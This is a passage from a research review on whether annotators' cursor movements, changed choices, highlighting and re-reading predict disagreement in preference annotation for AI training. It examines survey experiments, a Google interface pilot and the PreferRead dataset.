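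### Surveys in which researchers set the difficulty

Experiments with dots allow precise control of difficulty, but they involve no reading. Web surveys are closer to annotation because people read text and click an answer. Some survey researchers have written easier and harder versions of the same question and assigned them at random, so a difference in behaviour can be traced to the version rather than the topic or the person.

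Leipold and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments. They wrote eight general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each, and varied three features independently:

- Wording: a rarer word replaced a common one, such as "deities" for "gods", with almost no change in length.
- Answer options: the wrong answers were either easy to rule out or closely related to the right one.
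- Length: the question stood alone or came after sentences that contained no useful information.

This gives eight versions of every question. Each participant answered all eight questions, each in a different version. After exclusions, 292 people and 2,305 answers remained. Most participants were students, and the average age was 25. Rare words and closely related options both lowered accuracy, which confirms that they made the questions harder. Added length had no significant effect.

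All three features raised all three behavioural measures. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of each measure. Each effect is the change from the midpoint between the two versions to the harder or longer one, so the full difference between versions is twice as large.

| Feature | Pauses | Vertical reversals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer words | 0.131 | 0.038 | 0.166 |
| Closely related options | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.137 |
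| Longer text | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.312 |

Leipold and colleagues expected rare words to cause mainly pauses, because readers stop to work out what a word means. They expected similar options to cause mainly reversals, because the options were stacked vertically and undecided people would move up and down between them. Both predictions held when the two kinds of difficulty were compared only with each other. But the differences are small, and one cannot tell from a pause or reversal alone which kind of difficulty caused it.

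The similarity of the options, the most relevant feature for preference annotation, added about 0.4 reversals to an average of 3.7, 0.4 pauses to an average of 2.2, and 1.8 seconds to an average of 11.2. These effects are real but small compared with the ordinary variation between answers. If reversals followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a hard version would have more reversals than one to an easy version only about 53% of the time.

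#### Length as a confounder

Text length had the largest effect on every measure, including the two cursor measures that Leipold and colleagues had hoped it would not affect. They suggest that people may have searched the extra sentences for useful information, or may simply have moved the mouse along as they read. Since accuracy hardly changed, neither explanation requires extra doubt, though the first does require extra effort.

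The ranking is tentative because the researchers could not make the three changes equally strong. Adding whole sentences is a bigger change than replacing a word, and longer or shorter additions might have produced a different order.

In preference data, length could also be related to disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of diverging preferences in both of their samples. This finding concerns the difference in length between two responses more than their combined length, but both tend to be large when one response is very long. Such a pair would take longer to read and also divide annotators by taste. Time and disagreement would then rise together even if nobody felt any doubt, so an analysis has to account for length.

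#### Recognising difficulty from a single log

It is easier to show that harder questions produce more pauses on average than to tell from one person's log that a question was hard. In *Using mouse movements to predict web survey response difficulty*, Horwitz, Kreuter and Conrad (2017) varied the difficulty of scenarios in a laboratory study and confirmed with participants' ratings that the harder ones felt harder. Three movements predicted difficulty: resting the cursor on the question for over two seconds, resting it on an answer for over two seconds, and moving back and forth between parts of the page. Using these movements alongside response times predicted difficulty considerably better than response times alone. The back-and-forth movement closely resembles the loops that de Langis and colleagues measured in preference annotation.

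Results from a survey outside the laboratory were more modest. In *Predicting Question Difficulty in Web Surveys*, Fernández-Fontelo, Kieslich and colleagues (2021) tried to predict whether someone had received the easy or the hard version of three questions about work and education. The hard version of one question had long-winded answer options instead of concise ones, and the hard versions of the other two listed the options in shuffled instead of logical order. Between 501 and 551 people answered each question with a mouse. Guessing would be right half the time. The best models used response time, eight cursor measures, age and gender, and were right 66%, 59% and 59% of the time for the three questions. The best models without cursor measures were right 65%, 56% and 56% of the time.

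With about 500 people per question, gains of one to three percentage points could be due to chance, although all three questions showed a gain. The most useful measure was response time for the question with long-winded options, the delay before the first movement for one of the shuffled questions, and the cursor's maximum acceleration for the other. No single minimum pause length worked best for all three questions.

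Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues used eight ordinary questions to estimate how each person normally moved the mouse, then looked at departures from that baseline. For the question with long-winded options, this correction raised the accuracy of the best full model from 61% to 66%. Annotators usually judge many items, so such a baseline would be easy to calculate for them.

Several logs for the same item should help too. If we could correctly identify a hard item from one annotator's log 60% of the time, and errors were independent across three annotators, a majority vote of their logs would be right about 65% of the time. Combining logs this way helps estimate an item's difficulty, but not whether a particular annotator was unsure.

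#### Difficulty that people feel

The changes in these surveys were fairly mild, and some people may not have found the hard versions hard. Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, therefore had participants rate the difficulty of each question right after answering it. In their laboratory, 29 people answered 48 questions each. In earlier tests, about 80% of people had answered the easy questions correctly, compared with about 61.5% for the difficult ones. Vertical reversals, pauses, total pause time and cursor distance all rose with both the difficulty the researchers had set and the difficulty participants reported.

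This is closer to annotator uncertainty than the other survey results, because the ratings came from the person whose cursor was moving. It is unclear whether behaviour reflects felt difficulty better than designed difficulty. Liu and colleagues conclude that it does, based on models that combined cursor data with heart rate, skin and eye measurements to sort answers into four states, from relaxed and easy to stressed and difficult. Their best model was right 52% of the time for self-reported states and 45% for the states set by the researchers, but on a score that gives all four states equal weight, it got 0.35 for both. The higher accuracy may therefore only mean that some self-reported states were much more common than others, and so easier to guess.

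Half of the questions came with a 15-second countdown, which reduced the number of pauses and the total time spent pausing. Accuracy on the difficult questions barely changed, at 52% without the timer and 51% with it. The drift-diffusion model normally predicts more errors when people settle for less evidence, so perhaps participants mainly cut the time they would have spent checking. An annotator who rushes because the pay is per item could likewise pause less and look more decided without answering any better.

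The cursor experiments by Leipold, Fernández-Fontelo and Liu, each with colleagues, did not include changed answers, the survey equivalent of re-selections. Dirk Heerwegh examined changed answers together with response times in a web survey in 2003, and others have since combined the two. Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues suggest that future work add changed answers to models of question difficulty. For now, the best controlled evidence that difficulty makes people reverse a choice comes from dot-judgement tasks, which have a right answer and take about a second.

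## What did the first study of highlighting and changed top choices find?

The first study to look for a link between changed choices and disagreement in preference annotation was a pilot at Google Research. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) replaced an internal tool for comparing summaries and reported the results in *A Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparison*. They mainly wanted to know whether the new tool was robust, how long annotators took with it and how much they used its features. The finding about changed choices was a by-product, and the abstract does not mention it.

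Sian Gooding, the lead author, had already studied reading behaviour with Berzak and colleagues. *Predicting Text Readability from Scrolling Interactions* (2021) found that 518 participants scrolled differently through texts of different reading levels, and that these differences helped predict how readable a text was. The researchers could check their predictions against each text's known level. Summary comparisons have no known correct answers, so the pilot used agreement between annotators instead.

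### Two interfaces and two tasks

Six trained in-house annotators judged sets of five summaries of an article. In the old interface they picked the best summary, and in the new one they ranked their favourites and could highlight words. Each interface had its own batch of 500 articles, and three annotators judged each article's summaries, giving 1,500 annotations per interface.

The same six people used both interfaces, so a change of staff cannot explain any difference between the interfaces. However, any findings from the pilot about differences between annotators are based on only those six people, all experienced and all working for the company that built the tool.

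### What the annotators highlighted

The six annotators highlighted 1,836 words in total, or about 1.2 per annotation. One highlighted 509 words, more than a quarter of the total, or about two per annotation if the six shared the work equally. Another highlighted none, and highlight counts can't measure the uncertainty of an annotator who never highlights.

Gooding and colleagues noted that what annotators said about the tool might not match how they used it. Annotators employed directly by a company may feel they have to praise a new interface to keep their jobs, even if they don't find it useful. The researchers therefore considered the logs better evidence of whether annotators had adopted the tool. They also recognized that some annotators who didn't highlight might not be used to it yet and might start later.

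Nouns made up 64% of the highlighted words. This fits how the tool works, since clicking a name in a summary immediately shows the annotator where it occurs in the article. But the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how common nouns were in the texts, because even random clicking would highlight many of them.

The researchers also examined how much the two heaviest users' highlights overlapped on 71 documents. Overlap can help show whether people look for the same details, but two annotators might mark the same name because both doubt a claim about it or because both routinely check names. With only one pair, it would also be hard to tell a general pattern from two similar working habits.

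The pilot did not test whether the number of highlights predicted agreement on individual items. Gooding and colleagues describe annotators' preference for nouns and the stability of their choices, then conclude that "these behaviours are statistically significant" and can predict high agreement, but the statistical model behind that conclusion includes only changes of choice. They list the frequency of highlighting among the things they still intended to analyse.

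### Why agreement fell

Agreement was clearly lower with the new interface.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the best of five summaries | Rank the top few of five |
| Highlighting | Not available | Available |
| Articles | 500 | 500 different ones |
| Overall kappa, as stated in the text | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Average of the kappas printed for each pair of annotators | About 0.57 | About 0.44 |
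| Average for the annotator who never highlighted | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The overall kappas differ slightly from the averages of the pairwise ones, perhaps because the researchers gave more weight to pairs of annotators who had more articles in common. The lowest pairwise kappa for the old interface is also 0.36 in the text but 0.34 in the table. Neither discrepancy matters much, because the drop is about 0.13 on both sets of figures.

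If each of the five summaries were the top choice equally often, two annotators would agree 20% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.59 would then mean that they agreed on about 67% of articles, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean about 57%. With 500 articles per interface, this fall of ten percentage points is roughly three times its standard error, even if each article counts as only one comparison, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

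Gooding and colleagues attribute the drop to both the interface and the task, and suggest that choosing several summaries took more mental effort than choosing one. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the interface and the task. Earlier work gives some reason to suspect the task. *Comparative judgments are more consistent than binary classification for labelling word complexity* (Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues, 2019) found that people labelled difficult words more consistently when they compared words with each other than when they judged each word yes or no.

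The change of articles could also have contributed to the drop in kappa. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures from an earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% of the easiest. With two options and 50% agreement by chance, those percentages correspond to kappas of 0.3 and 0.6. The choice of items can therefore shift kappa by more than twice the drop in the pilot. There is no particular reason to think the second batch of articles was harder, but using the same articles for both interfaces would have ruled this out.

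A cleaner experiment would test picking one summary and ranking several, each with and without highlighting, on the same articles. Gooding and colleagues planned further experiments that would hold the task constant.

#### Practice with the new tool

Over the last 100 annotations with the new interface, kappa rose to 0.52, which the researchers take as a sign that familiarity matters. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If the figure comes from 100 comparisons between two people, its standard error is about 0.06, as large as the rise. Even if the rise is real, about half of the original drop remains.

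The average agreement between the annotator who never highlighted and their colleagues rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, while everyone else's fell. The averages in the table imply that the other five went from about 0.60 to about 0.44, so this annotator started well below the rest and ended slightly above them.

A rise of 0.02 is well within what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that highlighting made the others disagree more, perhaps by drawing each of them to different details. Someone who starts with unusually low agreement is also likely to move closer to the average the next time, whatever the interface. One person's results may be a reason to run an experiment, but the experiment would still be needed to test whether highlighting has an effect.

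### The link between changed choices and agreement

The pilot's most relevant finding for predicting disagreement comes from a mixed-effects model. Gooding and colleagues give its formula in the notation of the statistics program R:

agreement ~ uncertainty + (1|participant) + (1|task)

Here "uncertainty" is the researchers' name for how often an annotator changed their choice before submitting. The two terms in brackets give each annotator and each item their own baseline level of agreement. The researchers use the model to test whether agreement still varies with the number of changes after accounting for those baselines.

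Gooding and colleagues report a strong, statistically significant correlation between changes of choice and annotator agreement, and say that these changes can be used to predict the likelihood of high agreement. Their wording suggests that more changes went with less agreement, as one would expect, but the paper gives no coefficient to confirm the direction or size of the effect. It also reports no confidence interval and no test on annotations that the model had not already seen.

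The missing coefficient matters because even a weak correlation can be statistically significant with this much data. If all 1,500 annotations were independent, a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose, for example, that annotators changed their choice in half of the annotations. The result would be significant if they agreed with a colleague 59% of the time when they made no change and 54% of the time when they did. A developer who used such a signal to pick out contentious items would do little better than picking at random. If the figures were 70% and 40%, the result would also be significant, but the signal would be very useful. "Strongly correlated" suggests the more useful case, but readers have no number to check it with.

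The claim about prediction is stronger than the model supports. A model that fits existing data may predict new data badly, and this one uses a separate baseline for every item, estimated from labels that annotators have already given. A new item with a single annotation would have no such baseline. A direct test would hide the other annotators' labels for some items, predict agreement from one person's log, and compare the predictions with the hidden labels.

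#### What the count measures

Gooding and colleagues conclude that changes of choice reliably indicate annotator uncertainty. However, their model relates the changes to agreement, and people can disagree without being unsure, as with the cactus pair. Calling the number of changes "uncertainty" therefore assumes part of what the study sets out to show. Establishing a link with uncertainty would require a separate measure of doubt, such as a confidence rating.

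The researchers also describe the count in two ways, which leaves it unclear whether it covers only changes of top choice or every deselection. An annotator who lists four summaries has more opportunities to deselect something than one who lists a single summary, even if neither reconsiders their top choice.

This could link deselections to disagreement for reasons that have little to do with annotators changing their minds. Suppose an article has four good summaries. Annotators are likely to include more of them in their lists, reorder the lower places and deselect more often. They are also likely to disagree about which of the four is best. Deselections would then predict disagreement because both increase with the number of good summaries. That might still help someone find difficult items, but it would not show that the annotators who deselected most were the least sure of their top choice.

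Practice is another possible explanation. People probably misclick more often while learning a new interface, and agreement in the pilot also seems to have been lower at first. Changes and disagreement would then both decline over time, and they could be correlated even if doubt affected neither. The formula has no term for how far an annotator had got through the batch. The baselines for individual items might absorb some of this effect, but adding annotation order to the model would be a simple way to check.

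The result is still plausible. Changes of choice in the dot experiments were also more common when the evidence was weak, and near-equal summaries should make individual annotators less certain and more likely to disagree with each other. The pilot offers some evidence that the same thing happens in preference annotation, but no estimate that anyone could use to decide how many extra annotators an item needs.

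### Did the promised follow-up appear?

Gooding and colleagues call their work an initial exploratory study and say its main contribution concerns how task and interface design affect agreement. They planned to investigate how time, highlighting and the number of selections relate to task difficulty and the likelihood of agreement. They do not appear to have published such a study.

As of March 2026, the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, lists no later work on annotator behaviour under Sian Gooding's name. The pilot is the only paper there under Lucas Werner's name, and a 2025 paper listed under Victor Cărbune's is about how models reason over charts. Gooding and Cărbune worked together again in 2023 on *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, for which three people rated each of 900 model answers, but that project compared automatic metrics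 with human ratings. An internal follow-up at Google may exist.

#### Agreement without logs

In the closest later work, from the same year, Gooding and Mansoor studied what happens when a developer selects training data by how much annotators agreed. They used data from Stiennon and colleagues, in which many annotators sometimes judged the same pair of summaries. For one pair, 22 annotators split evenly, and for another, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor think agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality.

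They trained four reward models, each on a set of 2,000 comparisons. One set had the highest agreement available, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the set that matched the original spread was the most accurate, and the model trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

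The models' scores also reflected somewhat different standards of quality. Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For coherence, the correlation was 0.54 for the model trained on the spread, 0.35 for the one trained on high agreement and −0.13 for the one trained on low agreement. For factual consistency, however, it was 0.75 for the high-agreement model and 0.35 for the one trained on the spread. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample was similar to the spread, and its model did well on all four qualities they tested. The results are therefore stronger evidence against training only on low-agreement pairs than for any particular mixture.

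This gives developers a reason to predict agreement, because they could then choose a suitable mixture without paying several people to judge every pair. But Gooding and Mansoor calculated agreement from repeated labels and had no interaction logs. They cite the pilot only for its finding that the interface can influence agreement.

#### Signals from conversations

Gooding later returned to behavioural signals in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025), a study of about 2,100 conversations between people and an AI assistant. After each conversation, the person rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The researchers represented every turn as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then measured how long each turn took and how the conversation moved through that space, for instance whether it drifted from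 the person's goal.

A model that used only these measures predicted which of two conversations the same person had rated higher with 68.2% accuracy. A language model that read the transcripts reached 70.0%, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2%. For each of the 76 people in this test, the model was trained without that person's data, so the result shows that the signals can predict ratings by new people.

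The paper also gives details that the pilot lacks. Each additional turn was associated with a satisfaction rating about 0.076 points lower, with a standard error of 0.010. The effect is well established but small, since ten more turns would correspond to a difference of three quarters of a point. Some signals were not linearly related to satisfaction. For example, satisfaction was highest at intermediate gaps between turns and lower at shorter or longer ones. The pilot's formula, by contrast, assumes that every additional change of choice has the same effect, although going from no changes to one might mean something quite different from going from five to six.

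In their pilot, Gooding and Grefenstette tried to predict how satisfied one person was with a conversation, not whether several annotators would choose the same response. Gooding's website describes a continuing interest in signals from interactions between AI agents and people, and between agents. De Langis and colleagues later examined behaviour and agreement in the PreferRead dataset. They did not cite the pilot, and they analysed how people moved between texts instead of how often they changed their choice.

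## Does highlighting reveal uncertainty?

In Ana's log, she highlights "flood" in summary B two seconds before she selects B. The log doesn't show why. She may have wanted to find where the article mentions a flood or to mark what she liked about B, or the word may have made her doubt the summary. Each of these reasons for highlighting predicts something different about agreement between annotators.

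| | Search aid | Reason | Sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical words | Names, dates and numbers | Passages that favour one response over another | Passages in competing responses that the annotator cannot weigh up |
| Timing | Before the choice, followed by a look at the source | Around the time of the choice or after it | Before the choice, often along with re-selections |
| Annotators mark more when | There is more to check | There is more to praise or criticise | They find the choice harder |
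| Link with agreement | Weak, or positive because people catch the same errors | People who mark the same text make the same choice | More marking goes with less agreement |

The large share of nouns highlighted in the Google pilot best fits the use of highlighting as a search aid, but a highlighted noun can also be a reason for the annotator's choice or a source of doubt. One highlight can be all three, as when an annotator highlights a date to look it up because they doubt it, then rejects the summary because the date is wrong.

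To estimate how much each purpose contributes, researchers could write pairs of summaries that vary independently in how many names they contain and how close they are in quality. If annotators highlighted more when there were more names, but no more when the summaries were nearly equal, they would mainly be searching. If they highlighted more when the summaries were nearly equal, even with little to check, doubt would be a more likely explanation. Asking annotators how confident they are after each choice would help separate doubt from reasons, since an annotator with many reasons might highlight a lot and still be sure.

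### Measuring overlap

The reading of highlights as reasons concerns where people mark, so testing it requires a measure of overlap. The usual one is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. For the sets of words A and B that two people marked, it is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words both marked, divided by the number at least one of them marked. Suppose Ana marks "flood", "mayor" and "Tuesday", and Ben marks "flood", "mayor", "bridge" and "closed". They share two of five different words, so J is 0.4. If Ben had marked "bridge", "closed", "repairs" and "June" instead, he would still have marked four words, but J would be 0. The counts may say something about how much effort each person made. Only the overlap can show whether they relied on the same parts of the text.

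The index falls when one person marks much more than the other. If Ana marks only "flood" and Ben marks ten words including "flood", J is 0.1, although Ben marked everything Ana did. Unlike kappa, the index also doesn't correct for chance. Two people who mark words at random in a 20-word summary will have an average J of about 0.07 if they each mark two words, and about 0.34 if they each mark ten.

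Even people who have the same reason in mind don't highlight exactly the same words. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received 201 items from an existing dataset, each with a label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an overlap of 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the dataset's original highlights. An overlap of 0.7 therefore doesn't rule out that two people had the same reason.

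### Do people who agree mark the same text?

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether web pages were relevant to a search query. In one version of the task, workers also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Five workers judged each of 700 pages. The researchers discarded judgements whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's for the same page, and combined the rest. This raised accuracy against expert assessors' labels from 92% to 96%, so workers who chose similar excerpts were apparently more often right.

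A larger study by mostly the same researchers did not reproduce the result. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements of 5,000 pages and applied the same filter. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.9% with majority voting, and from 79.8% to 74.9% with a method that also estimates each worker's reliability. The studies differed in several ways, including the pages and the order in which workers saw them, so it is hard to say why the filter failed. The expert labels were also a doubtful standard. When the researchers examined 200 pages on which the crowd and the experts had disagreed, they sided with the experts on only 51.5% of them.

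Kutlu and colleagues also give an example of people who marked the same text and still disagreed. For a query about how to identify a Norway spruce, four workers chose excerpts containing the same description of the tree's size and shoots. Two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant. They seem to have agreed about what the page offered but not about how much information was enough.

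Hate speech annotators' highlights also overlap about as much when their labels differ as when they match. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted words to justify their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined posts on which the workers had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

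Muhumuza and colleagues argue that these workers read the posts in the same way but disagreed about where offence becomes hatred. They stress that 73.1% of the pairs with different labels had an overlap of at least 0.3, but this is weak evidence, because people who each mark half of a short post will often reach 0.3 by chance. The comparison between the two kinds of pairs is more convincing. However, all the pairs came from posts where two workers agreed and a third didn't, so the comparison can't show whether overlap is higher when all three agree, which we would need to know to predict disagreement.

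Even one person can give different labels for the same reason. Riedler and colleagues had annotators judge statements against a text and against a picture. One annotator labelled a statement "neutral" in one format and "contradiction" in the other, and both labels depended on whether the evidence placed the scene in Colorado.

Written explanations follow labels somewhat more closely than highlights do. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared explanations from four annotators per item and found them moderately more similar when more annotators had chosen the same label. This may be partly because people tend to state their conclusion when they explain a choice, whereas a highlight contains only the evidence.

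*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary preference annotation. Four annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in pairs of long model responses, gave reasons for each mark and chose the better response. On the 100 items that all four judged, kappa was 0.47 for the choice, but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators who marked different passages didn't necessarily disagree. They weren't asked to mark every strength and weakness, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked might have endorsed a colleague's complaint about it. The measure was also strict, since two people can criticise the same sentence but start their highlights at different words.

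Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean careless work either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models that marked problems such as translation errors and propaganda techniques. The two agreed only moderately, although the models made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers.

Marked text may be more useful for finding agreement that is less reliable than it looks from the labels. Kutlu and colleagues considered 27.1% of the crowd judgements they agreed with to be right by accident. For example, an excerpt from an entirely different page suggests that the worker guessed. In the medicines pair, Ana and Ben make the same guess, so their labels look as reassuring as in the Canberra pair. If both highlighted only a technical-sounding phrase, a reviewer would at least have a reason to look again.

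### What does the amount of highlighting measure?

Experiments on reading give some idea of when and why people highlight. Researchers distinguish two ways highlighting might help readers. Choosing what to mark may make them think about the text, and the marks may make passages easier to find later. In *Reading multiple documents on a health-related issue* (2022), 95 university students read five one-page texts about ultraviolet radiation and health, some of which contradicted each other, and then wrote an essay without access to the texts. About half had a highlighting tool, and all but two of those students used it, making an average of 91 highlights each.

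The readers made 86% of their highlights on first reading a text, often before they could have compared it with the others. If annotators do the same, most of their highlights will come too early to reflect doubt about which response is best. Annotators may behave differently, because they can keep the texts in view and don't have to remember them for an essay. Logged highlight times would show whether annotators also highlight mostly on first reading.

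Students who had the tool also spent longer on the first reading, even after the researchers subtracted highlighting time, and less time re-reading. They returned to the texts about as often as the other students. If uncertainty is measured by time spent re-reading, an annotator who highlights might therefore look more certain than one who doesn't, only because the marks make it quicker to find things. The tool helped students connect information across texts only if they re-read often, and this result appeared when the researchers counted returns of at least three seconds but not when they used a one-second minimum.

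The number of highlights per student had a standard deviation of 42, and it was not unusual for one student to make twice as many as another in the same texts. *SwissGov-RSD* (2025) similarly reports that some annotators marked more passages than others when looking for differences in meaning between related documents in two languages, though their overlap was broadly comparable. A raw count would make people who mark more look less sure, when they may only have a lower threshold for marking.

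What people highlight also seems to matter more than the act of highlighting. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning* (2024) found that highlighting did not in itself help students reading on a screen, but the quality of what they highlighted contributed to how well they understood the text and applied what they learned.

To tell whether an annotator is highlighting more than usual, a researcher has to know how much that person usually highlights. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), shows how much data this might take. They trained classifiers to recognise which of four annotators had written an explanation and chosen its label. After they reduced the influence of the item's content, a classifier was right about 57% of the time from a single example and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25%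 for guessing. If the same pattern holds for highlighting, one item will be a poor guide to an annotator's habits, but a few dozen might be enough.

In preference annotation, the number of highlights can also reflect the quality of the responses. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked, across 277 responses. Two poor responses could therefore attract many highlights even if one was clearly worse, while two excellent responses could attract few even if it was hard to choose between them. If the number of highlights measured doubt, one would expect more of them when the choice was hard.

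### Optional and required highlights

When highlighting is optional, an annotator who highlights nothing may have been sure. They may also have checked the facts by eye, never learned to use the tool, or hesitated over tone, which is hard to locate in any particular word. Averaging the zeros with the other counts treats all of these people as confident. It is safer to analyse separately whether someone highlights at all and how much they highlight when they do. For an annotator who never uses the tool, like the one in the Google pilot, the count should be treated as missing.

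Requiring at least one highlight would remove the zero counts, but it would also change what a highlight means. An annotator who chose almost at random would still have to mark something, and would probably look for a passage that makes the choice seem reasonable. If most annotators mark only one passage, the number of highlights will hardly vary between easy and hard items. Some annotators will also meet the requirement dishonestly. In Kutlu and colleagues' study, 11.5% of the excerpts came from pages other than the one the worker was judging.

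Requiring highlights can also change the judgements themselves. In McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, kappa for whether a page was relevant was 0.61 when workers gave only a judgement and 0.79 when they also had to supply an excerpt. The researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating agreement, so the increase came from asking for them. They suggest that having to justify an answer makes people think more carefully and discourages cheating. Higher agreement is useful to a developer, but requiring highlights may reduce the disagreement that a researcher wants to predict.

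The size of the required passage also matters. McDonnell and colleagues chose not to ask for keywords because single words revealed little about how workers reached their judgements and might encourage them to look only for words from the query. In preference annotation, requiring a single word could similarly lead people to focus on differences they can point to, such as a wrong date, rather than differences in tone or structure.

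The extra time is modest. Experienced workers took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without one. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 455 seconds to compare two responses and mark passages with reasons, against 419 seconds for the comparison alone.

A compromise is to ask for a highlight but offer a button for "nothing in particular". McDonnell and colleagues offered a similar option for pages whose text didn't support the judgement, such as pages made up mostly of images, and workers used it in roughly 10% of cases. The button would separate people who found nothing worth marking from those who ignored the tool. It would also be the quickest way to finish, so researchers would need to check whether some annotators press it on almost every item.

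## Do re-reading, looping and time predict disagreement?

Annotators have to read the text even if they ignore a highlighting tool. In PreferRead, people uncovered the text with the cursor, which let de Langis and colleagues test whether annotators who disagree also read differently.

The researchers took 1,000 random items from the "helpful" part of a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant (Bai et al., 2022), leaving out the longest tenth. The average item had 356 words, 84 in the prompt and 272 in the two responses. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid each person $3 to judge ten items, so that every item had three annotators. Participants chose the more helpful response and then picked a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise".

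The participants disagreed often enough to give plenty of disagreement to predict. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. With two options that people choose about equally often, this means two annotators agreed on about 63% of items, compared with 50% by chance. All three agreed on fewer than half. The participants matched the original dataset's label 59% of the time, though Bai and colleagues had agreed with their own annotators only 63% of the time.

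### How large are the differences?

De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who agreed on an item with pairs who disagreed. They used chi-square tests for behaviours that either happened or didn't, and t-tests for averages.

| Signal | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed | Test (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common | χ² = 11.25, p = 0.001 |
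| Loops | Less common | More common | χ² = 9.42, p = 0.002 |
| Path length | 2.42 moves | 2.56 moves | t = 3.3, p = 0.001 |
| Reading time | 315 ms per word | 338 ms per word | t = 2.73, p = 0.006 |
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% | t = 0.4, p = 0.683 |
| Overlap in words read | 0.16 | 0.13 | t = 2.33, p = 0.021 |

Word coverage is the share of words the cursor rested on for at least 160 milliseconds. Overlap is the Jaccard index for the words two annotators spent some time on. The researchers treat the overlap result as only close to significant after correcting for multiple tests. Annotators who gave the same reason for their choice also agreed slightly more often, but that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

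The significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although the tests don't account for each person judging ten items. Unlike the Google pilot, PreferRead reports enough numbers to calculate how large the differences are.

Annotators who disagreed made 0.14 more moves between texts, or about one extra move in every seven judgements. Path length had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the gap is about 0.14 standard deviations. If path lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgement from a disagreeing pair would have a longer path than one from an agreeing pair about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

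The gap in reading time is slightly smaller, at about 0.12 standard deviations. This is an estimate from the t values, which should be roughly proportional to the effect sizes because both t-tests compared the same two groups. With a gap of this size, a random judgement from the slower group has a 53% chance of taking longer per word than one from the other group. The gap is 23 milliseconds per word, or about six seconds over the 272 words of two average responses.

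The paper gives test results for re-reading and loops, but no rates of agreement. We can estimate the rates by assuming that each test covered about 3,000 comparisons, one for each pair of annotators on each item. Annotators re-read something in 54% of judgements and looped in 17.7%. The chi-square of 11.25 for re-reading then implies that annotators agreed with a colleague about 65% of the time when they re-read and about 59% when they didn't. For loops, the estimates are 57% with a loop and 64% without one.

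By these estimates, a developer who sent every judgement containing a loop to an extra annotator would check 18% of judgements and catch about 20% of the disagreements. Checking the same number of judgements at random would catch 18%.

### Why re-reading and looping point in opposite directions

Re-reading is associated with agreement and looping with disagreement, even though looping is a kind of re-reading. Only about a third of the judgements with re-reading contained a loop, and separating these from the rest resolves the apparent contradiction.

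| Behaviour | Share of judgements | Estimated agreement with another annotator |
|---|---|---|
| No re-reading | 46% | 59% |
| Re-reading without a loop | 36% | 69% |
| Loop | 18% | 57% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed number of comparisons and on which of the paper's two definitions of a loop the test used, but the overall pattern is more reliable. If annotators who loop agree less than average and annotators who re-read agree more than average, those who re-read without looping must agree even more than re-readers as a whole.

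What they were doing is less certain. If a single return trip counts as a loop, they must have gone back by way of the prompt, perhaps to check a response against the question. If a loop requires two return trips, many may just have looked once more at a response they had already read.

De Langis and colleagues interpret much of the re-reading as a final check. Annotators re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of judgements and the one they rejected in 25.4%. When they re-read anything, they returned to the chosen response last in 74.0% of cases. An annotator making a final check already has a favourite, which may not be true of one who goes back and forth between responses. The reading order doesn't prove that annotators were checking, though, because reading a response last might also make them more likely to choose it.

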